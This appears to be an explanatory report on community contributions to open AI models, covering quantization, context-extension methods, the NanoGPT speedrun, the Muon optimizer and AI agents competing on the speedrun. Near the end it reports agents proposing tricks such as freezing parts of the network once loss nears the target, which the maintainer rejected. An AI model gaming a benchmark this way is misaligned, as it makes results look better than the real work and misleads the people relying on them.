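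Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this estimate of the lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and companies with closed models don't always release their best models. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On narrower tests, Epoch AI's lists from autumn 2026 show lags of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

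None of these figures measures what a community adds to a model after its release. The leading open-weight models now come mostly from well-funded companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which train them from scratch. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, more than 120 times as much as LLaMA-13B. The lag would shrink if these companies bought more processors and grow if they stopped publishing parameters, even if outside developers' work didn't change.

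Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 nearly six months later, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Better training methods could explain that, but so could learning from the output of closed models or tuning to public tests. Measuring the community's share of the improvement would require comparing an open-weight model as released with its best derivatives a year later, on new private tests and with the same run-time compute. Meta's average of nearly 10% is the closest published figure, but it lacks a named baseline.

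## Running LLaMA on home computers and extending its context

In 2023, while Alpaca and Vicuna were changing how LLaMA answered questions, other developers outside Meta were working on two practical limits. The smallest LLaMA model needed 14 GB of memory, more than most home graphics cards had, and none of the models could process more than 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) at once.

Programmers got around the memory limit by storing the parameters less precisely, often with methods from universities. Hobbyists themselves found some of the best ways to extend the context, and AI companies then adopted them.

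### Storing parameters in fewer bits

Meta distributed LLaMA's parameters as 16-bit numbers. Quantization replaces them with small integers, which need fewer bits. A program divides the parameters into small blocks and gives each block its own scale, because most parameters are fractions close to zero and rounding them directly to whole numbers would destroy the model.

With 4 bits, the integers can run from −7 to 7. Take a block of four parameters in which the largest, ignoring signs, is 0.70. The program sets the scale to 0.70 / 7 = 0.1, divides each parameter by the scale and rounds the result. To use the parameters later, it multiplies the integers by the scale again:

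| Original | Divided by 0.1 | Stored integer | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.7 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0 |

Each error here is at most half the scale, or 0.05. But one unusually large parameter can make the others in its block much less accurate. If the second number were −7.0, the scale would be 1 and the other three would all become 0. Smaller blocks limit how many parameters are affected, but they require storing more scales.

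For a model with 7 billion parameters, the memory needed is:

- At 16 bits: 7 billion × 16 / 8 = 14 GB
- At 4 bits: 7 billion × 4 / 8 = 3.5 GB

If every 32 parameters share a 16-bit scale, each parameter takes 4.5 bits on average, and the total is about 3.9 GB.

### Why the model also writes faster

To write one token, a program has to read all of the model's parameters from memory, but it performs only about two operations with each. On most home computers, the reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a laptop can read 100 GB and perform 2 trillion operations per second. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each token takes:

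| | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the parameters | 140 milliseconds | 35 milliseconds |
| Arithmetic | 7 milliseconds | 7 milliseconds |

The laptop can do both at once, so the slower of the two determines its speed. Quantization raises that speed from about 7 tokens per second to about 28. It also adds a few operations, because the program usually has to turn the integers back into fractions before multiplying. Run-time compute, counted in FLOP, therefore reflects almost none of this gain.

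A busy server benefits less because it can read each parameter once and use it for many customers' tokens, so arithmetic takes up more of the time. The same is true when a model reads a long prompt, since it processes many tokens together.

### llama.cpp, GPTQ and QLoRA

Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp on 10 March 2023, about two weeks after Meta announced LLaMA. He had earlier rewritten OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper to run on ordinary computers. llama.cpp's stated goal was to run LLaMA on a MacBook with 4-bit quantization. It reduced the 7-billion-parameter model to 4 GB and the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8 GB. Willison had both running on his laptop within a day.

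Within three days of the release, other people had the smaller model running on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer with 4 GB of memory, and on a Pixel 6 phone. The Raspberry Pi took about 10 seconds per token and the phone took 26. Even on the Raspberry Pi, a 100-word answer would take over 20 minutes, so these were more demonstrations than useful tools.

The first version of llama.cpp rounded each parameter separately. Elias Frantar and co-authors at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and ETH Zurich had already published a more careful method, GPTQ, in October 2022. GPTQ runs sample text through the model and rounds the parameters to keep each layer's output close to the original, rather than each individual parameter. Suppose two inputs to a layer are nearly always equal. If rounding raises the first input's parameter by 0.04, GPTQ can lower the second's by 0.04 before rounding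 it, and the errors largely cancel. It works through the layer this way, adjusting the parameters it hasn't rounded yet. Frantar's team needed about four hours on one A100 to process a model the size of GPT-3.

QLoRA, published by Tim Dettmers and co-authors at the University of Washington in May 2023, made it possible to fine-tune a quantized model. It stores the original parameters in 4 bits, leaves them fixed, and trains small LoRA matrices at 16 bits. Its 4-bit values are spaced more closely near zero, where most parameters are. At 4 bits, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA takes about 33 GB, so the team could fine-tune it on a single 48 GB graphics card. Standard fine-tuning needs more than 780 GB. Like LoRA, QLoRA mainly saves memory.

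### How much quality the model loses

Researchers often measure the damage by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the model's loss. A model with a perplexity of 11 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

In the llama.cpp project's own tests in 2023, simple 4-bit rounding raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 5.91 to 6.16, or 4%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the increase was from 5.25 to 5.39, or less than 3%. The larger model at 4 bits was therefore clearly better than the smaller one at 16, and took up little more than half the memory. The main argument for quantization is that, in a fixed amount of memory, many imprecise parameters are usually better than fewer precise ones.

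The argument stops working somewhere below 4 bits. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025), which shows that GPTQ is equivalent to a known algorithm for finding nearby points in a grid, gives these perplexities for Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters on Wikipedia text. HPTQ is a newer method from the same paper, and the bits include the scales:

| Average bits per parameter | GPTQ | HPTQ |
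|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 11.01 | 11.01 |
| 4.125 | 11.96 | 11.27 |
| 3.125 | 15.20 | 12.51 |
| 2.125 | 357.69 | 22.58 |

At about 2 bits, GPTQ leaves the model useless. The newer method does far better, but it still doubles the perplexity.

Going from 11.01 to 11.96 raises the loss by about 3.5%. That is roughly like losing half the training compute, if a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 11%, as Kaplan's team found. With HPTQ at 4 bits, the equivalent cut in compute is closer to a fifth. These figures are approximate because Kaplan's models and test text were different.

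GPTQ at 4 bits did more harm to this recent model than simple rounding had done to LLaMA-7B. One reason may be that Meta trained the newer model on up to 9 trillion tokens, or nearly 3,000 per parameter, compared with 149 for LLaMA-7B. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Tanishq Kumar and co-authors trained hundreds of small models and found that, for a given model size, quantization does more damage when the model has been trained on more tokens. Past a certain point, extra training made the quantized model worse even though the original kept improving, possibly because a heavily trained model makes fuller use of each parameter's precision and so loses more to rounding. However, their largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters. The newer Llama is also less than half the size of LLaMA-7B, which would make it more fragile anyway.

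Perplexity can also miss damage to particular skills. Ruikang Liu and co-authors tested reasoning models in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025). Storing the parameters in 4 bits barely reduced accuracy, but using fewer bits risked large drops, especially for smaller models and harder problems. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) points out that many comparisons mix different models and tests, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of each file format. It therefore compares llama.cpp's formats on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, using perplexity and tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following.

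Developers can avoid much of the quality loss from quantization by preparing a model for it during training. OpenAI did this for most of the parameters in its open-weight gpt-oss models, which it released in August 2025 with those parameters stored at just over 4 bits each.

### How LLaMA keeps track of word order

A quantized LLaMA could still read only 2,048 tokens. The limit came from the way the model represents each token's position.

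In attention, the model computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier one. Both are lists of numbers, and their product determines how much the earlier token influences the current one. On its own, this product ignores word order. Rotary position encoding, which Jianlin Su and co-authors introduced in 2021, adds the order by rotating each query and key by an amount that depends on its token's position.

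It groups each list into pairs and treats every pair as an arrow on a dial. LLaMA-7B's queries and keys have 128 numbers each, or 64 dials. For a token at position m, the model turns the arrow on dial j by an angle of

m × θⱼ, where θⱼ = 10,000^(−2j/128) and j runs from 0 to 63

The first dial turns by about 57 degrees per token and the last by less than a hundredth of a degree. Turning two arrows by the same amount doesn't change the angle between them, so position affects the product of query and key only through the distance between the tokens. The fast dials distinguish neighbouring tokens, and the slow ones indicate rough distance across the whole text.

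This fails on texts longer than those used in training. The slowest dial would need about 54,000 tokens for a full turn, so during training on 2,048 tokens it never turned more than 14 degrees. Longer texts turn it to angles that were absent from training. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) shows that attention scores which stay between −1 and 1 within the trained range can exceed 8,000 outside it. LLaMA-7B's perplexity on books rose from 7.2 at 2,048 tokens to more than 1,000 at 4,096. The model even failed to use information only 100 tokens away from the question when both were past the limit.

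### Squeezing the positions together

Position interpolation fits the longer text into the range of positions the model already knows. If L is the original length and L′ the new one, each position m becomes

m′ = m × L / L′

To extend the context from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, the program divides every position by 4. Token 8,000 gets position 2,000, and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a position apart. The model was not trained on fractional positions, but the angles they produce lie between ones it was trained on. As Su explains in a post on these methods, neural networks usually handle inputs between their training examples better than inputs beyond them, so a little fine-tuning is enough.

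A pseudonymous developer, kaiokendev, and Chen's team at Meta found this independently in June 2023. Kaiokendev described it in a blog post about training SuperHOT, a fine-tuned LLaMA, and extended the context to 8,192 tokens. Chen's team learned of the post just before releasing its own paper. The team also proved that the upper bound on interpolated attention scores is about 600 times lower than the bound on extrapolated ones, and tested the method on models of up to 65 billion parameters.

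These are the team's perplexities for LLaMA-7B on a collection of books:

| Version | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.20 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned on longer text only | 7.21 | 7.34 | 7.69 |
| Interpolated, then fine-tuned | 7.13 | 6.96 | 6.95 |

With interpolation, perplexity falls as the text gets longer, which suggests that the model uses the additional text. Interpolation without fine-tuning gave a perplexity of 16.1 at 8,192 tokens, and 200 steps of fine-tuning reduced this to 7.12. The full 1,000 steps covered about half a billion tokens, or 0.05% of LLaMA-7B's original training data.

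Chen and colleagues also hid a five-digit number in a long stretch of meaningless text and asked the models to repeat it. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, the interpolated models could retrieve it from anywhere in 8,192 tokens. The model fine-tuned without interpolation reached only 2,560 tokens after 10,000 steps. The test was lenient, since a model passed at a given distance if it succeeded in 20% of attempts.

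Interpolation made the models slightly worse on short texts. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, LLaMA-7B's score fell from 76.1% to 73.2% when the team extended its context to 8,192 tokens, and to 64.7% at 32,768. Crowding the positions probably makes it harder for the model to tell the order of nearby words.

### The Reddit post

Days after Meta's paper, a Reddit user called bloc97 posted a remedy for this crowding, titled *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn, and RoPE for rotary position encoding.) bloc97 argued that slowing all the dials equally blurs the positions of neighbouring tokens, and that it is better to leave the fast dials nearly unchanged and slow the slow ones.

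The change replaces the number 10,000 in the rotary formula with a larger base. For an extension by a factor s, the new base is

10,000 × s^(128/126)

For s = 4, this gives about 40,900. The first dial then turns at the same speed as before, the last turns at a quarter of its old speed, and the others slow by amounts in between. The change took three lines of code. The author, who wrote that he "just derived this formula during lunch", had no resources for fine-tuning.

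According to the Reddit post, LLaMA-7B could now read 4,096 tokens with little loss and no fine-tuning. Later tests confirmed the advantage over plain interpolation, but also showed that the method fails before it reaches the intended length, because some of the middle dials still turn slightly beyond the range seen in training. The user therefore has to set s higher than the extension needed. In the post, the setting was 8, compared with 4 for plain interpolation.

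### From Reddit to YaRN

Some of the same people produced the improved version. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) combined the ideas from Reddit and GitHub into one method and tested it systematically. The contact addresses in the paper, "bloc" and "emozilla", match the names of two of the original posters. Their co-authors included researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit group, and the University of Geneva.

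YaRN treats each dial according to how often it turns within the original context. For LLaMA-7B, with the recommended settings, it works like this:

- 17 fast dials make more than 32 full turns in 2,048 tokens. YaRN leaves them unchanged, which preserves the order of nearby words.
- 23 slow dials make less than one full turn. YaRN slows them by the full factor s, exactly as interpolation does, so they never leave the familiar range.
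- YaRN slows the 24 dials in between by intermediate amounts.

YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by (0.1 × ln s + 1)², or about 1.3 for s = 4. This keeps attention from spreading too thinly across the larger number of tokens in a longer text. None of these changes adds compute at run time, apart from the compute needed to read more text.

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA-7B, using ten long mathematical documents. The left column shows an extension to 8,192 tokens without fine-tuning, and the right column shows an extension to 32,768 tokens after 400 steps of fine-tuning. The original model's perplexity at 2,048 tokens was 4.05.

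| Method | 8,192 tokens, no fine-tuning | 32,768 tokens, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | 6.18 | 3.57 |
| NTK-aware | over 10 | 8.49 |
| YaRN | 3.65 | 2.77 |

With its setting doubled to 8, the NTK-aware method scored 4.24 at 8,192 tokens, much better than interpolation. The right column may understate how well interpolation works, because Meta had fine-tuned for 1,000 steps, not 400.

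Extending LLaMA-7B's context to 32,768 tokens with YaRN took 128 A100-hours, less than 0.2% of the model's original training time. YaRN then extended Llama 2's context from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens. The extended Llama 2 models retrieved a number hidden in the text more than 99% of the time, although the texts used for fine-tuning were only half as long as the new limit.

Repeating a number from a long text is much easier than reasoning about the text, so this result shows only the minimum a useful long-context model should do. Peng and colleagues also describe the effect on short tasks as minimal, which seems generous, since the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 55.8% to 51.9% on MMLU. A further idea from emozilla reduces such losses by applying no scaling while the text is short and increasing s only as the text grows past the original limit.

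### Which later models used these methods

AI companies adopted the hobbyists' ideas within weeks. Alibaba's Qwen 7B used NTK-aware scaling with emozilla's adjustment for length. Meta's Code Llama, released in August 2023, raised the rotary base to 1 million. Peng and colleagues identify this as the change bloc97 had proposed. Meta's team gave the change a different name, so they may have reached the idea independently.

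YaRN has lasted longer, with DeepSeek using it in late 2024 to extend V3 from 4,096 tokens to about 128,000, and OpenAI using it in gpt-oss. *Long Context Experiments*, the documentation of a small software project called Forgather, describes the scaling in Llama 3 as a version of YaRN's treatment of fast and slow dials. In the project's own tests, simply raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 made the biggest difference.

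Extending the context is the clearest case in which hobbyists discovered a method instead of adapting one. The work suited them unusually well because they could change a few lines of code, run an open model on a home computer and see within minutes whether perplexity had risen sharply. But kaiokendev and bloc97 built on rotary encoding, which professional researchers had developed, and Meta would have published interpolation without them.

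Training LLaMA for longer on 2,048-token texts wouldn't have enabled it to read 8,192 tokens, so the gain from extending its context has no equivalent in training compute. The longer context also uses memory that quantization had saved. A model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. At 16 bits, these take about half a megabyte per token for LLaMA-7B, or 4.3 GB at 8,192 tokens, which is more than the quantized model itself.

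### Frontier performance on one graphics card

Epoch AI has estimated how long it takes for the performance of the best models to reach a home computer, in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025). It compared the best models of any kind with the best open-weight models that fit on NVIDIA's top gaming card at the time, and measured the average distance between the two trends:

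| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of benchmarks) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (votes by users) | 12.4 months |

The data end in August 2025, so the lag may have changed since. The first three measures overlap because the index includes the two benchmarks below it.

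Epoch AI attributes the trend to distillation, better graphics cards and growing training budgets for open models. It doesn't say how much each contributed, but its data allow a rough estimate.

**Quantization** determines how large a model fits in a GPU's memory. Epoch AI assumes 4-bit parameters and reserves about 8.6 GiB (gibibytes, slightly larger than gigabytes) for the stored keys and values and other needs. The RTX 4090 can then hold about 27 billion parameters and its successor, the RTX 5090, about 40 billion. At 16 bits, they can hold only 7 billion and 11 billion. On GPQA Diamond, the best listed model that would fit on an RTX 5090 scored 62.6% at 16 bits and 74.0% at 4 bits. The frontier rose by about 2 points per month over this period, so the gain from quantization equaled five or six months of frontier progress.

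Better hardware contributed less. The best model that fit on the older card scored 68.9%, about 5 points below the best that fit on the newer one, a gap equal to two or three months of progress.

**Better small models** made the largest difference over time. In April 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3 with 14 billion parameters scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. A year later, Alibaba's Qwen3 of about the same size scored 60%. Both models can run on the same graphics card with the same number of bits per weight. Part of the gain comes from reasoning training and longer answers, and part from training on the output of larger models.

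These figures depend on a few models, so they indicate only the relative sizes. They also probably overstate what quantization adds, because Epoch AI collected published scores and did not retest the models at 4 bits. Those scores mostly leave out any performance lost to rounding.

Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of small models. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, slightly above what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored the previous October. But on MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects, it scored 52% and Claude scored 77%. Epoch AI notes that the lag in real use may therefore be somewhat longer, and the 12-month lag in users' votes also suggests this.

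## The NanoGPT speedrun: a public contest to train faster

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model from scratch to a fixed loss in the shortest time. They work on training itself, whereas the people who quantized LLaMA or extended its context were improving a model that Meta had already trained. Between May 2024 and June 2026, the record fell from 45 minutes to 77.5 seconds.

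### Rules and records

The contest began with a program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that reproduces the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. On eight H100 processors, it took 45 minutes to train a model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. (A loss of 3.28 is a perplexity of about 27.) Keller Jordan then made that result the target of a public contest. Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, give these rules:

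- Everyone uses eight H100s.
- Nobody may change the stream of training or test text, though contestants may change how much of it the model processes at once.
- The average loss must be 3.28 or lower, and contestants must submit enough repeated runs to show this at the 1% significance level.
- Contestants may not add compiler settings of their own, because some of these save a few seconds of training but take half an hour to prepare.

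Everything else is allowed, including redesigning the network. The clock doesn't count compilation, which takes about seven minutes the first time.

These rules make the speedrun the cleanest public record of how a community improves training. The hardware and training text are fixed, so faster chips and better data can't explain the gains. Each entry builds on the previous one, so the total speedup is measured directly rather than estimated by multiplying gains from separate papers. Anyone can rerun the code. All but one of the first 41 records have a public log, and the exception is the record that introduced the contest's most famous invention.

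| Record | Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's program |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 min | The Muon optimizer |
| 5 | October 2024 | 15.2 min | Several changes to the network's design |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 min | A faster attention library and longer stretches of text |
| 20 | January 2025 | 2.99 min | A mix of long and short attention, and other changes |
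| 41 | October 2025 | 2.35 min | A variant of Muon |
| 78 | March 2026 | 85.6 s | Many small changes since October |
| Student entry | May 2026 | 81.2 s | An adjustable gate in the attention layers |
| Recursive's entry | June 2026 | 77.5 s | Changes found by an automated research system |

Progress has been uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months, partly through ideas that nobody had published elsewhere. Recent gains are small. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students ran dozens of failed experiments to save 0.6 seconds.

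The statistical rule has also had a loophole, because contestants who changed only the systems code didn't have to test the loss. In theory, such changes couldn't affect it. Later tests showed that at least two of these records, and probably four, had an average loss of 3.281, just above the 3.28 target. Jordan blamed a change of his own and let the records stand.

### What made training faster

Sorting the first 41 records by their main change, and multiplying the gains within each group, gives a rough breakdown of the 19-fold speed-up to October 2025:

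| Area | Speed-up | Largest contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the network | 3.3 times | A new activation function, shortcuts between layers, extra embeddings |
| Reach of attention | 1.7 times | The FlexAttention library, windows that widen during training |
| Optimizer and batch size | 1.5 times | Muon |
| Learning rate and rotary encoding, changed in one record | 1.4 times | |
| Systems code | 1.4 times | Sharing Muon's work among the processors, newer versions of PyTorch |
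| Numerical precision | 1.1 times | 16-bit intermediate results, 8-bit numbers in the last layer |
| Data handling | 1.04 times | Starting batches at the beginning of a document, loading text in the background |

Many records combine several changes, and the gain from each depends on what came before it, so other people would sort them somewhat differently. The figure for data is tiny because the rules forbid better text.

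The design changes mostly help the model learn more from each token. Shortcuts carry the output of an early layer directly to a much later one. The extra embeddings are tables with an entry for each token. They add parameters but almost no arithmetic, because the program only looks up the entry. Limiting attention to a window of nearby tokens saves arithmetic. One record used YaRN, the method for extending LLaMA's context, to adjust the model as its windows widened.

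In April 2026, METR sorted 77 records by where their ideas came from, with help from an AI model. Existing techniques that contestants used unchanged made training 6.7 times faster, existing techniques they adapted made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest made it 1.6 times faster. Most of the speed-up therefore came from updating a 2019 design with what researchers already knew. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

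### Saving time without saving compute

The contest measures time, so a run can set a record without using less compute. In October 2024, Jordan upgraded PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, to version 2.5. Training the same network on the same number of tokens then took 12.0 minutes instead of 13.1, an 8% drop, because the newer version kept the processors busier. The number of FLOP stayed essentially the same.

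Over the whole contest, the reductions in training time and tokens are much closer. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's page from early 2025, lists 3 minutes and 0.73 billion training tokens, compared with 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens for Karpathy's program. Time had fallen by a factor of 15 and tokens by a factor of 13.7.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach had AI models estimate the training FLOP of each record and found that FLOP fell almost as fast as training time. Together, the changes that saved time without saving FLOP made training only about 1.1 times faster.

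That looks too low next to the 1.4 for systems code in the breakdown above. One likely reason is that some systems records only recovered time lost to earlier changes. For example, Muon at first slowed each training step, and record 6 reduced the delay by dividing Muon's work among the processors. Gundlach also points out that Karpathy's program was already highly optimized, so software may have mattered more before 2024. His rough estimate for 2019 to 2024 is a little over 2, but GPT-2's original cost is so uncertain that the gain could be almost nothing.

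### How Muon works

An optimizer is the rule that turns the measured errors into changes to the parameters. Most language models have used Adam or a close relative, which sets the size of the change for each parameter separately. Muon, by Jordan and several collaborators, treats all the parameters in a layer's weight matrix together. At each training step it does the following:

1. It computes the gradient G, a matrix that shows how the loss would change with each parameter in the weight matrix W.
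2. It adds G to a fading sum of earlier gradients, M ← μM + G, where μ is slightly below 1. This is momentum, which smooths out the noise from individual batches. (Muon actually uses Nesterov momentum, which gives the newest gradient a little more weight.)
3. It replaces M with the nearest matrix that is, roughly speaking, orthogonal.
4. It subtracts a small multiple of the result from W.

The third step, orthogonalization, is new. Any matrix can be written as M = USVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of independent directions and the diagonal matrix S contains their strengths, called singular values. In a typical update, a few directions are far stronger than the rest, so the weights barely change along the others. Orthogonalization drops S and keeps UVᵀ, which gives every direction a strength of 1.

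Computing U, S and V exactly at every step would be too slow. Muon instead divides M by its overall size to get X, then repeats this formula five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

The formula keeps the directions the same and changes each strength s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Suppose an update has three directions with strengths of 0.995, 0.1 and 0.01. Over five rounds, the second goes from 0.1 to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. The other two both end at about 0.70, so the weakest direction has about the same influence as the strongest, despite starting about a hundred times weaker.

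The results settle between about 0.7 and 1.1 rather than at exactly 1. Jordan and his collaborators chose the three constants to raise small values quickly, and found that the leftover variation did no harm. An AI agent later reached a similar conclusion in an experiment by the company Prime Intellect. It found constants that bring the strengths much closer to 1, but the trained model's loss was slightly worse.

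For this model, Jordan and colleagues report that Muon needs about 1.5 times fewer training tokens than Adam, uses less memory, and adds less than 2% to the time. When they introduced Muon, the record fell from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. They had worked out many of the details in an earlier speedrun for image recognition. The idea of using this kind of formula came from a paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who had studied an older optimizer called Shampoo.

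### What a speedrun can't measure

Gundlach estimates that the contest corresponds to a 1.6-fold gain in efficiency per year. He spreads the record's roughly 30-fold improvement over the seven years from GPT-2's release to 2026, because the early records mainly applied techniques that researchers had developed since 2019. The estimate depends heavily on this choice, since the same improvement spread over the contest's two years would be more than fivefold per year. The longer period seems better for measuring the field's progress.

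He also warns that the contest may exaggerate progress. Contestants have spent two years tuning for one loss, on one dataset, at one model size. Some of their improvements may be what he calls scale-specific, working only at 124 million parameters. If spread evenly over time, the speedrun's gains would imply a 6.8-fold improvement between 2019 and 2023, while his team's experiments on individual innovations account for only a 2.85-fold improvement. He suspects tuning to the benchmark explains part of the gap, though his team may also have missed some innovations.

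A contest at a fixed size can also understate progress. The largest gains Gundlach's team had measured came from changes that help more as compute grows, such as the switch to Transformers. A model that trains in 80 seconds would not reveal this effect, and Gundlach finds no clear example of such a change among the speedrun's methods.

### Do the gains carry over to larger models?

Jordan agrees that some of the methods are unlikely to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. One example is logit softcapping, which limits how strongly the model can favour any one token. However, the project has tested larger models, and two results allow a rough comparison with the small one:

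| Model | Gain over Karpathy's program | Gain on the small model at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, January 2025 | 12 times faster (5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes) | 15 times |
| 1.5 billion parameters, October 2024 | 2.5 times cheaper ($576 to $233) | 3.4 to 3.8 times |

Most, but not all, of the gain remained in both cases. The second comparison is less exact because the target was a score on the HellaSwag benchmark instead of a loss.

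Karpathy has since brought many of the speedrun's changes into nanochat, his program for training a small chatbot. In a post that Willison quotes, he says that three hours of training, for about $73, can produce a model that beats the largest GPT-2 on a combined score from 22 evaluations. OpenAI's original training cost about $43,000. Much of that 600-fold saving comes from cheaper hardware and better data rather than from the speedrun.

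Muon is the only idea from the speedrun that has had a real test in frontier models. Moonshot AI reported that training with Muon was about twice as compute-efficient as training with the standard optimizer, and used a version of it to train Kimi K2. Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5. But developers rarely repeat a large run with a different optimizer, so Kimi K2 shows that Muon works at that size but not how much compute it saved.

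Wen and co-authors (2025) give a reason to doubt the factor of two. They carefully tuned the settings of each optimizer, including the standard one, and found that the advantage of newer optimizers shrank as models grew. A new optimizer can look better than it is when the old one is badly tuned. On a separate speedrun track for optimizers, which counts training steps instead of seconds, better settings alone reduced the steps Muon needed from 3,325 to 3,250.

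Wen's models were much smaller than Kimi K2, so their trend may not continue to that size. Even so, a careful comparison of many optimizers deserves more weight than a developer's report about the one it adopted. Muon probably saves compute in large models, but a twofold saving looks optimistic.

### What another 1% costs

The speedrun also offers a way to compare AI agents with human researchers, because people have already worked hard on the problem. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for this called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The measure assumes that agents run out of ideas sooner, so an agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget but less on a larger one.

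To estimate the human labor involved, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These took about 142 hours and produced a total gain of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, and got a similar figure after correcting the estimates against the interviews. METR settled on 16 hours for each 1%, which costs very roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

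The labour cost of each 1% cut in training time has been stable since January 2025, even though the training time has halved. Before that, it was only about $200, because contestants were mostly copying known techniques. METR estimates total labour at about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

The records may have taken considerably more work than METR counted. One of the two contributors estimated that he also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than METR's average of 24. METR's count also leaves out the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the records.

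### AI agents on the speedrun

METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve on record 78. Each could run experiments on 32 H100s, which accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that look faster but aren't. METR therefore timed the best versions again.

After this check, the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which gave them horizons of $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The results for the two newest models depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

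| | Gain after retesting | Horizon if humans need $1,000 per 1% | $2,500 per 1% | $10,000 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

By the middle estimate, each agent spent thousands of dollars on experiments to match one or two typical human contributions. METR thinks a more economical harness would cut the cost but not raise the horizons much, because the agents' progress levelled off.

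The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two newest models' ideas would be acceptable, but those ideas accounted for only 50 to 60% of the time saved. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading text, which the model found by examining its own timing logs. He rejected tricks such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Most of the other ideas were "fiddling with knobs", in his words, and less useful for other models.

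METR started agents from a recent record because, when it had earlier started them from a record set in November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 openly applied improvements it remembered from later records. None of the models showed any knowledge of the records after number 78.

Other groups have reported larger gains. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) describes a system that runs many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. The system reduced the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, or 2.8%. At METR's rate, the same reduction would have cost about $7,000 in human labour, but the system's expenditure horizon can't be calculated without a record of what the search cost at each stage. Recursive reported this result itself, although it has published the code for others to check.

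The broadest comparison, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), covers 153 runs by 18 models on the optimizer track, without internet access. The agents began with a version that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry had a claimed result of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, Opus 4.8 39% and GPT-5.5 8%.

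Nearly all the models had similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The best ones ran better experiments. They repeated tests that gave borderline results, returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed, and removed old improvements that no longer helped. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

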